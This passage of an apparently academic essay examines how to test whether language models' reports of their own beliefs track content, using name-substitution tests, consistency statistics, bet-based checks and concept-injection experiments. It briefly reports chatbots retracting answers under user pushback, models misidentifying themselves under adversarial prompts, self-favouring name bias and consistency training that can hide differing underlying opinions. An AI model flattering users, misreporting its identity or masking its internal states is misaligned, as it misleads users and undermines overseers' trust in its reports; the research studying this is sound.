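In the last row, C's reports changed on 45 of the 70 co-referring pairs with agreeing answers, which a change of wording alone can't explain. The experimenter would then need a finer measure of the first-order answers, such as the probability C gives to "yes".

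A hundred pairs would be too few for a real study. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly ±0.12 for A and B and ±0.20 for C. Model B's true score could therefore be as high as 0.16, which would mean that its reports keep some fine-grained content. Narrowing B's margin to ±0.05 would take nearly 600 pairs.

The score would also credit a model that answered yes for "Pelé" and no for his full name but reported the opposite beliefs, because its reports would preserve the difference between the names even though they were wrong. The experimenter should therefore also record how often each report matches the model's answer under the same name.

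### The transparency objection

Model A's score of 0.84 looks like good evidence that its reports preserve modes of presentation. The main objection comes from an observation the philosopher Gareth Evans made in 1982. If someone asks you "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", you consider the same facts as you would if asked "Will there be a third world war?", rather than examining your own mind. Philosophers call belief transparent because a question about what you believe leads you to think about the world.

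Evans didn't explain how to get from a conclusion about war to a conclusion about oneself, as *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* points out. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, discusses a rule that Alex Byrne proposed for this step:

If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

A model could respond to questions like "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?" by working out whether Pelé is a footballer and putting "I believe that" in front of the result. Its reports would then differ whenever its answers to the plain factual questions did, and it would score close to 1 without representing its own beliefs. A learned rule about sentences like Moore's could have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues found that the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning about such sentences.

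The second part of the objection concerns the wording. The experimenter chose the name "Pelé", and the model only had to answer "yes". Its report keeps the mode of presentation because the question supplied it, so the report doesn't show which name the model would use if it had to choose one.

How much the first part matters depends on what we want from a report. Byrne thinks that people who follow the rule come to know their own beliefs. The rule makes them believe that they believe *p* only when they have judged that *p*, so it nearly always gives a true result, and nobody can use it to learn about anyone else's beliefs. This is still puzzling because political turmoil in Eastern Europe doesn't seem to be evidence about anyone's beliefs, as *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, notes. But if the rule works, a model that follows it gives true reports of its current opinions,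 and those reports keep whatever name the question used.

Gertler replies that the rule can create the belief it reports. Someone with no opinion about whether it is raining may respond to "Do you believe that it is raining?" by looking out of the window, seeing rain and saying yes. The report is true by then, but it doesn't show what the person believed when asked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. To discover an existing belief, people must rely only on evidence they already had. A model in a substitution test should likewise have no search tools and no documents about Pelé. Even then, it may form an opinion for the first time when asked.

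Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat transparent procedures as too easy to count as introspection in the strong sense, which requires a system to represent its own representations. They also set a weaker condition, that nobody should be able to work out the correct report from the input alone. They applied this condition to an earlier experiment on conflicts between a fact a model has stored (Paris is the capital of France) and a contrary statement in its prompt (Rome is the capital of France). In that experiment, models learned from examples to predict a measure of how the two competed in their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial vectors for two words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers did at least as well as the models. For Gemma 3-27B, they reached 57 and 50 per cent on the two versions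 of the task, compared with the model's 48 and 42.

The substitution test needs a similar control, in which a classifier predicts model A's reports from the names and properties alone. If its predictions are as accurate as those based on A's own first-order answers, the reports may depend on something as simple as how famous each name is.

### Reports in the model's own words

The experimenter can deal with the wording problem by not supplying the name. If someone asked Lois to list the people she knows and say what she believes about each, she would list Superman and Clark Kent separately. Similarly, an experimenter could ask a model to list musicians and say what it believes about each, then check whether David Guetta and Jack Back get separate entries with conflicting beliefs. Most names of interest would never come up, though, so lists are better for finding examples than for measuring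 rates.

Invented material gives more control. Suppose a model reads made-up news stories about a courier and a violinist, which only imply that the two are the same woman. One story mentions that the courier speaks Greek. The experimenter chats with the model about the violinist's latest concert, then asks, "Who in these stories do you believe speaks Greek?" A model whose reports keep fine-grained content should answer "the courier" or use a paraphrase such as "the woman who delivers parcels". If its reports keep only the referent, it could also answer "the violinist", especially since the chat has just described her that way. A model that echoes recent wording would also answer "the violinist". To distinguish echoing from keeping only the referent, the experimenter can repeat the test with a chat about an unrelated landlord. Only the echoing model should then answer "the landlord".

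This solves the wording problem but not the transparency problem, because the model could still answer by working out who speaks Greek. To solve the transparency problem, we need questions about belief that can't be answered using facts about the world.

### Telling the model that *a* is *b*

The experimenter can create such a question by starting new sessions with the statement that Pelé is Edson Arantes do Nascimento, then asking the original questions. If the model, like Lois, had not known that the two names refer to the same person, its first-order answers under the two names should now agree. Its reports of its beliefs should also come to agree if they track fine-grained content, but should still differ if they echo the wording, because the wording of the questions has not changed.

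Some sessions should mention both names without saying they refer to the same person, since just seeing "Pelé" might help the model recall facts about football. Others should say the names refer to different people. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used a similar control in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* when telling models who they were. Besides "You are ChatGPT", they tried "You are not ChatGPT", which contains the same name but didn't have the same effect.

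Agreement after the disclosure doesn't answer the transparency objection, because a model that follows Byrne's rule would change its reports too. It is more useful to ask about the past: "Before you read that statement, did you believe that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was a footballer?" A model that answers only by considering whether he is a footballer will now say yes. If the model denied this in the earlier sessions, the correct answer is no. Similarly, once Lois learned the secret, she could say that she used to believe that Superman could fly but not that Clark Kent could.

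A model might still get this right by guessing. Full names are often obscure, so "no" is a sensible guess about what any AI system would have believed. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. It tested how well 12 models could predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was compared with other models' predictions about themselves. The models seemed to be using a general theory of AI assistants. Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates 0.15 lower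 for themselves than for a generic agent.

That study was about behaviour, and models may report their beliefs more accurately than they predict their actions, but its controls apply directly here. The experimenter should also ask whether a capable AI assistant would have believed that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was a footballer, and put the original question to other models. The most informative pairs are those on which a model's answers differ from those other models would give.

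Pepillo II, whose sport Pythia-12B recalled only under that less standard name, is a promising case. We could ask a model in that position which of the man's two names it finds more helpful for recalling his sport. No fact about football answers this question, and a guess based on which name is standard would be wrong. (Pythia-12B itself is probably too weak to understand the question.)

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to answer such questions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that models trained only to make certain decisions also began to describe the preferences behind them faithfully, but much later in training than they learned the decisions. At one checkpoint, performance on the decisions was 0.92 and the faithfulness of the reports had risen to 0.83. So good behaviour doesn't automatically produce accurate reports, at least for preferences.

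### "I" and the model's name

So far, we have swapped terms for what a belief is about. We can also swap terms for the believer, by asking a Qwen model "Does Qwen believe that Pelé is a footballer?" instead of "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?" This kind of swap doesn't normally change whether a belief report is true. If Lois is the newspaper's best reporter, then the newspaper's best reporter believes everything that Lois believes. So if the model answered the two questions differently, we would learn nothing about how it thinks of Pelé. It might not connect "you" with "Qwen".

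A belief about oneself is the harder case. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry then realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

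No other term for Perry can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Perry points out that "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his action equally well if he had believed that he was de Gaulle. A de re belief about the right man doesn't explain why he stopped either, because he might have seen himself in a mirror and believed that the man he saw was making a mess, without realising who it was.

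A report that keeps only the referent therefore loses something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking John. John curls into a ball, and his companion runs for help. The entry also describes David Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is. Some philosophers deny that such beliefs form a special category, but Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he intended.

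Language models can be in a position rather like that of Lewis's gods. Lehr and colleagues gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. Through its public website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with good words and its rival with bad ones 90 to 98 per cent of the time. Through the API, where no hidden instruction identified the model, it did so 51 to 53 per cent of the time, about chance. When the researchers added one line telling it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91 to 94 per cent. GPT-4o had plenty of information about GPT models throughout, but it apparently lacked the equivalent of "I am John Perry" when no instruction identified it.

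The bias also appeared under false identities. When told that it was a rival model, GPT-4o preferred the rival more than 99 per cent of the time. Models even favoured "Kingo", a nonexistent language model, when told that they were Kingo. This looks more like following an instruction than discovering one's identity. But telling the models to be neutral left Gemini's bias unchanged, which is some evidence against simple role-play. The test measured word associations in models from 2024 and 2025, not belief reports.

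The identity check is therefore essential for a model's own name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0 when asked "Which version of Claude are you?" *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the models that gave a false identity claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Even a correct answer isn't conclusive. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model just because it learned to say so in training.

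Another difficulty is that "I" and the model's name may refer to different things. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) consider five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained five open models on statements of each view. Before this training, the models accepted in fewer than 1 per cent of responses that an identical copy running elsewhere was themselves. Training them to identify with their weights raised this to 70 per cent, while training them to identify with the running process left it at 0. If "I" refers to the running process and "Qwen" to a family of models, the model's reports using each term may differ and both be right.

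Šekrst doubts that the "I" in some models' reports refers to any one thing. When Šekrst asked the small OLMo 2 model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 cases. Šekrst accepts that inconsistent descriptions don't prove that "I" fails to refer, since a speaker can say contradictory things about one object. But such inconsistency would make a test on "I" very hard to score.

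Replacing "you" with a name can also change other features of the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald found that how well models detected a planted thought in another system depended heavily on prompt length. The models often still did better when asked about themselves, but the effect of prompt length left Lederman and Mahowald less confident that the models had direct access to their own states.

The experimenter should therefore score self-referring terms separately and choose the properties carefully. "Will end when this conversation ends" may be true of a running process and false of a model family, so a difference between the model's answers for "I" and "Qwen" would be uninformative. "Comes from Alibaba", the company that develops Qwen, is true of the process, the weights and the family. If a Qwen model said it believed this of Qwen but not of itself, it would be in much the same position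 as Perry before he looked in his own cart.

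## What agreement between answers can and cannot show

Substitution tests are one kind of consistency test, in which an experimenter asks for the same content in several ways and measures how often the answers agree. A raw percentage can mislead because answers can agree by chance. Suppose a model says yes to 90 per cent of questions under one name and 90 per cent under another. Even if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard correction is the statistic kappa:

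κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the model's answers actually agreed on 91 per cent of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Answers can also disagree by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Let *q*ₐ be the probability that the model says yes when the question uses the name *a*, and *q*ᵦ the probability when it uses *b*. Two answers under *a* agree with probability *q*ₐ² + (1 − *q*ₐ)². One answer under each name agree with probability *q*ₐ*q*ᵦ + (1 − *q*ₐ)(1 − *q*ᵦ). If we average the same-name agreement over the two names and subtract the cross-name agreement, we get

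(*q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ)².

Repeating the question under both names therefore isolates the effect of the name. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, same-name agreement averages 0.67 and cross-name agreement is 0.58, a difference of 0.09. An experimenter who repeated the question only under *a* would compare 0.82 with 0.58 and attribute the whole difference of 0.24 to the name, although most of it is noise.

The answers in a consistency test can differ in several respects, and agreement means something different in each case.

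| What changes | Example | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Is Pelé a footballer?" and "Is it true that Pelé is a footballer?" | The answer is stable |
| The name | "Is Pelé a footballer?" and "Is Edson Arantes do Nascimento a footballer?" | The information is available under both names |
| Assertion or belief report | "Is Pelé a footballer?" and "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?" | What the model says about its beliefs matches what it says about the world |
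| Report or choice | "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?" and an offer of a bet on it | One state may lie behind both |

Lois would answer consistently in every row except the second, so a high overall consistency score could hide the one disagreement that matters here.

Agreement is also easy to get when all the questions are in one conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in the main conversation, but the number it named in the copies changed on 43 per cent of turns. It may never have settled on a number, and just given answers consistent with its earlier ones. Long conversations can also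 change a model's opinions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Both problems are further reasons to ask each question in its own session, as the substitution test does.

### Multisense consistency

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) based an early consistency test on Frege's observation that "*a* = *b*" can be informative when "*a* = *a*" is not. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, they argued that a model that grasps what an expression refers to should respond consistently however the referent is presented, and called this multisense consistency.

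An obvious objection is that Lois understands whom "Superman" refers to and still answers differently about Clark Kent. To exclude such cases, Ohmer and colleagues had the model write its own paraphrases and translations, so that it should know they were equivalent. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, on simple factual questions and four standard language benchmarks. They also asked each English question twice to measure noise.

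When the questions were about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, the model's answers to the original wording and to an English paraphrase agreed 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for two runs of the original. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its answers in English and German agreed only 51.2 per cent of the time. Translating the instructions caused most of that disagreement. Agreement was 57.9 per cent when the researchers translated only the instructions and 88.5 per cent when they translated only the sentences. The model apparently interpreted the sentences in much the same way in both languages, but not the task.

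Accuracy limits how much two sets of answers can agree. If each question has one correct answer, and the model gets a proportion *A*₁ right in one wording and *A*₂ in the other, then their agreement *C* satisfies

*A*₁ + *A*₂ − 1 ≤ *C* ≤ 1 − |*A*₁ − *A*₂|.

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in German must give the same answer in both languages on between 40 and 80 per cent of questions. GPT-3.5's agreement was well below the upper limit in nearly every test. But the noise baseline was measured only in English, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of translation if the model's answers were less stable in other languages than in English.

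Ohmer and colleagues point out that agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of shared content than agreement on right ones. A model can learn separately from English and German texts that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it is much less likely to learn the same mistake from both. GPT-3.5's answers agreed across languages less often when they were wrong, which suggests that it had learned some of its correct answers separately in each language. This comparison needs questions with many possible answers, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree. For belief reports, "Which sport do you believe he played?" is therefore better than "Do you believe that he was a footballer?"

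The test also assumes that a model will use an equivalence it can state. *A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) describes a small pilot in which an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, didn't. It gave the same correct distance for Venus every time but made up facts about Phosphorus, an ancient name for the planet. Yet when asked directly, it agreed 90 per cent of the time that the two are the same. The name may have added to the confusion, because phosphorus is also a chemical element. The chemistry model that could name some molecules from their strings also passed an identity check and still gave different answers.

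Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides mainly negative evidence. Failure shows that a model has not reliably connected the different wordings, but a model that passes may have either connected them or learned to answer each one separately.

### Asking chatbots about their own disagreements

If a model's answers disagree, we can ask it whether they are inconsistent. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, did this with four chatbots from 2024. They asked about knowing how to do something, a concept on which English and Japanese speakers disagree. Suppose someone has never skied but has studied textbooks and videos about it. In earlier research, 68 per cent of Japanese speakers said that this person knew how to ski, compared with 19 per cent of English speakers. The pattern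 reversed for someone who had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. In that case, 79 per cent of English speakers said that the person knew how to sing well, compared with 17 per cent of Japanese speakers.

Microsoft's Copilot matched the human pattern in both cases. It answered yes about skiing all five times in Japanese and never in English, and the results for singing were the reverse. ChatGPT answered no to both questions in both languages, even though both chatbots used the same underlying model, GPT-4o. The difference presumably came from how the companies had adapted the model.

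The researchers then told the chatbots that they had answered differently in other chats and asked for their real answers. When the question had been the same both times, no chatbot defended the difference. When the question had been in two languages, Copilot accepted that it had been inconsistent, but it didn't always correct itself in the same direction, so the disagreement remained. Gemini denied the inconsistency three times, always in Japanese, and its explanations weren't very consistent with each other.

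These admissions are weak evidence about what the chatbots believed. Asking "What is your real answer? Please think again" invites a retraction, and chatbots often give way when a user pushes back. A useful control would be to tell a chatbot that it had contradicted itself when it hadn't. If it apologised as readily as when it had, its admissions would not be evidence about the original answers.

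"Yes" in Japanese and "no" in English may also both be true. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that the English and Japanese phrases express different concepts even though each is the correct translation of the other. If so, the disagreement is neither ignorance nor error. An experimenter who wants to test the effect of a name should therefore change only the name, as Ai and colleagues did with cities, and keep the rest of the question in one language.

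### Assertions and belief reports

An assertion and a belief report can disagree even when the name and the language stay the same, as in "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As we saw, Zheng and colleagues found that models judge such sentences much as people do, and accept them far more often when the speaker, Robin, is reading the first half aloud.

Their controls rule out the explanation that a classroom scene makes everything sound acceptable. With reasoning mode on, acceptance rose by 53 points for the sentence Robin read but by only 6 for an ordinary coherent sentence, and it fell by 4 for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half wasn't on the worksheet. Rewording the original sentence made little difference overall, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

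The models had more trouble connecting what Robin says with what she believes. In one example, engineering evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin's fear leads her to believe that it isn't. Most models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, which suggests that they treat people as asserting what they believe, even against the evidence. They did not predict that she would say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence and asked what state the speaker might be in, many of the same models judged Robin's state possible. With reasoning mode on, models gave such inconsistent answers for 27 to 58 per cent of the states in which they had predicted that the speaker would not use the sentence, depending on the model family.

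Zheng and colleagues also analysed 1,741 written chains of reasoning. When the sentence had no context, 70 per cent of the chains stated a rule about the paradox or about assertion and then immediately rejected the sentence. None worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Written reasoning can inaccurately describe how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the mismatch.

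All of this concerns Robin's beliefs. To test a model's reports of its own beliefs, we could ask "Is the gate closed?" and "Do you believe that the gate is closed?" in separate sessions and count how often it says yes to the first and no to the second. A low count might mean only that the model was following Byrne's rule or a rule it had learned about Moore's paradox. A high count might mean only that the model was trained to deny having beliefs. Such a model would say no to every question about them, so denials that varied with the topic would be more interesting.

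### Whether reported beliefs predict choices

A choice is a better check on a report than another statement is, because it requires the model to apply the belief to a task. Smolin and Wilder, whose study treats belief as a hidden variable behind 16 outputs, divided those outputs into three reports of probability and 13 decisions. They inferred the hidden variable from one group and predicted the other. Write *z* for the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(*z*) for its log odds, log(*z*/(1 − *z*)). For each decision *j*,

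logit P(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

The restriction on β*ⱼ* means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour, so calling that number a belief would explain nothing.

Predictions worked in both directions, and for highly capable models they accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, using a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of using all the other outputs. So asking a strong model how likely something is can be a good way to measure its belief, at least on the three topics in the study.

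Weaker models were less consistent when the same decision was described differently. For example, three of the prompts should lead to the same choice: screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least a third; screen if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm; and accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to screen, while the strongest models showed almost no such difference. A weak model's refusal to bet may therefore reflect how it treats bets rather than what it believes about the patient.

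Smolin and Wilder didn't vary the names of things, but their method could be adapted to do so. They found that reports usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same written reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. We could similarly check whether a report about furze predicts bets about furze better than bets about gorse. It should for Penny, who doesn't know that furze and gorse are the same plant. If a model's reports and bets were consistent within each name but differed between names, that would be much stronger evidence of two opinions than a difference between two single answers.

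### Separating explanations that predict the same answers

If a model gives the same answers about something under two different names, its beliefs may have coarse-grained content, so that only the referent matters. But they may just as well have fine-grained content if the model knows that both names refer to the same thing. Once Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman, she will say that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent can fly, but she can still think of him in two ways.

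We can tell these apart by asking the model to suppose that the identity is false. If Lois's informant were wrong, she could easily say which of her old beliefs were about which man. Poernomo notes a similar idea in the philosophical literature on mental files, where learning an identity links two files without merging them. To test a model, we could train it on invented facts about a courier and a violinist, assigning each fact to one of them at random. We would also train it on the statement that they are the same woman. We would then ask, "If they had turned out to be two people, which of them would speak Greek?" A model that had kept only the referent would be right half the time. One that had kept the modes of presentation should do better, even if the question used new descriptions such as "the woman who delivers parcels". The facts would have to be in the training data, not the prompt,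 where the model could reread them. A failure in this proposed test would be ambiguous, because the model might have forgotten how it learned each fact.

Disagreement between answers has more possible causes. Nishida and colleagues found that changing a name often changes whether a model can recall a fact, so a wrong answer under one name needn't reflect a conflicting belief. An experimenter can check for this by offering the correct answer as an option. A person who has forgotten what Jack Back does for a living may recognise "DJ" in a list, but Lois will not choose "can fly" for Clark Kent, because she has reasons to reject it. The experimenter should also offer the same options for an invented name, to estimate how often the model would pick the correct answer by guessing.

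| Result | Explanations to separate | Extra measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Coarse content, or fine content with a known identity | Ask which facts would go with which name if the identity were false |
| Disagreement | Fine content or failed recall | Offer the correct answer as an option |
| Disagreement | Fine content or noise | Repeat the question under both names |
| Disagreement | Failed recall or noise | Repeat the question, then see whether a cue restores the correct answer |

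The measurements work best together. For instance, the test for noise alone may not distinguish a model with fine-grained content from one with poor recall. Both may pass it, since each will reliably answer differently under the two names.

Disagreement may also mean that the model has no beliefs on the subject. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes violating the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from not being subject to them at all, like a toaster. Lois is subject to the norms and satisfies them, even though she gives different answers about the same man under different names. So we can't treat every disagreement between names as a fault to remove.

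### Training models to be consistent

Developers could train a model to give the same answers under co-referring names. This would be useful for facts such as an author's birthday, which a model should be able to give under both the pen name and the real name. But it could make belief reports less informative. Suppose a model has different opinions under "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", and training rewards it for reporting the same belief under both. It might learn to match its reports without changing the underlying opinions. Its substitution score would then fall towards zero, and we might wrongly conclude that it had never had two opinions.

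Luo and colleagues give some evidence that training can make a model outwardly more consistent without making its underlying answer much more stable, and the reverse. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on conversations from the number game that contained no contradictions. The share of its conversations with a contradiction fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but the rate at which its secret number changed fell only from 37 to 32 per cent. With a different training objective, which penalised changes in the model's probabilities for each number, the secret number changed on only 14 per cent of turns, but every conversation still contained a contradiction. The results varied a good deal between conversations. Both measures also depend on what the model said, because the researchers found out the secret number by asking it.

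The main reply is that training a model to say something may also change what it believes. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all expressed one belief about the self, such as that one is incapable, but hardly ever stated it. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire about other things, such as how they would explain events and what they would remember. The models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 16.7 per cent of the time before training, and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards.

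Different negative beliefs had different effects, and training on neutral replies didn't reproduce them, so this was more than a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was larger when the sentences were the model's own replies (22.0 points) than when they were examples on a therapy worksheet (11.2 points). Training on reports of belief, in which the model speaks for itself, might therefore be especially likely to affect the beliefs.

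When asked factual questions whose answers they knew, models given the "incapable" training replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those given the "capable" training. The training seems to have changed what the models believed about themselves, or at least something that affected many tasks. But it also made their answers less reliable evidence of what they knew about the world.

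Hofweber and colleagues give another reason to think that training can affect beliefs. They argue that a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, and that rewarding truthful answers can give a model's internal states that standard. On their view, consistency training alone would not make a state a belief, because a model can give the same wrong answer under both names. Such training could still change beliefs the model already had.

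We could find out which effect consistency training has by applying it only to belief reports, not to other uses of the same names. Before and after training, we would ask the model first-order questions, offer it bets and ask about consequences of the belief under each name. If only the reports came to agree, the training would have hidden a difference. If the other responses came to agree too, it would probably have changed the beliefs. The test should include pairs of names that refer to different things, because a model could also learn to give the same answer whichever name is used.

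## Whether reports depend on the content of an internal state

Substitution and consistency tests compare a model's answers with one another. A model could pass them by following rules about how to talk, even if its reports didn't depend on any internal state. A more direct test is to change the state, keep the question the same and see whether the report changes.

### How concept injection works

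Concept injection means adding a vector associated with a concept to a model's activations and asking the model what it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced it as a test of introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For the concept of bread, it works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations, *a*, at one layer of the network just before it answers "Tell me about bread." Do the same for 100 other words and subtract their average: *v* = *a*(bread) − average *a*(other words).
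2. Choose a strength, α, and add the vector to the activations *h* at that layer, so that they become *h* + α*v*. Start just before the question and continue throughout the answer.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so in half the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Have another model grade the answer. To pass, the answer must be coherent, report an injected thought, and name bread or something closely related. A model that mentions bread first and only then reports a thought fails, because it could have worked this out from its own words.

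Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already produced. The model must also have registered that it is in the state, rather than the state merely causing it to speak.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model output "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation may then push it to finish with "love". The answer would be accurate and grounded, even though the model had not recognised any internal state. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, because the stimulation does not push it towards answering "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence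 and allows that the model may register only one property of the thought, such as its being out of place. In that case, the "yes" would be grounded in the presence of a state but not in its content.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". One response to an injection of "ocean" was that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm, so an injection can affect what a model says without the model reporting it. Other answers were imprecise. For "secrecy", Opus 4.1 suggested something to do with concealment or privacy, which the grading rules allow. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

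Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence that a report can depend on content. The model read an unrelated sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but the researcher wrote "bread" as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model normally replied that it was an accident. It said this less often if the researcher had injected the bread vector while it was reading the sentence. Injecting another word's vector, or injecting the bread vector afterwards, did not have the same effect. The model only had to say whether it had meant the word, so being pushed to talk about bread doesn't explain the result. Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether a word fits its earlier activations.

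### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the basic experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tried each concept at many layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials on Qwen. Neither model reported an injection in control runs, but Qwen had only 30 of these, and a model with a false-alarm rate of almost 10 per cent could produce no false alarms in 30 runs.

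Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30, in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers. It named the concept most often at layer 70, but in only 13.9 per cent. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 per cent for detection and 12.9 per cent for naming, both at layer 30. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The others also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

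Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if the model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should be related to the right answer. Their grading weakens this argument because it counted related concepts as correct. It accepted "weather" for "lightning", for example, so related answers were rarely counted as mistakes. But even with this lenient grading, the model did not give a correct answer in most of the cases where it detected something.

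Some of the detections may not be genuine either, because an injection can make a model more likely to agree with strange claims. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it could feel hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result at this layer. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

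A priming experiment tested whether detecting and naming depend on the same process. The researchers replaced the model's standard reply to the explanation of the experiment, "Ok.", with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent) and detection by up to 11.4 points (from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent). Without an injection, neither model ever reported a thought in response to the out-of-place word.

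The prime gives away the answer, so it would help with naming on almost any theory. Two further experiments on Qwen are more informative. When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injections were in the later layers. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. We would expect this if Qwen detects an anomaly and then either gives a default guess early or keeps writing until the vector pushes it to the right word.

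Content-agnostic detection can still be easier for some concepts than for others, just as a smoke alarm may respond more readily to burning plastic than to burning paper but make the same noise for both.

### Information about nine concepts

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. The model stores intermediate results from earlier text, so some trace of the injection could remain. When the prompt accurately described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

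The researchers then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, such as cats, bread, death and programming, and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so the model couldn't rely on a favourite number. They measured how much the answer revealed in bits of mutual information. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that they injected *i* and the model chose *j*,

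*I* = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) log₂ [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))].

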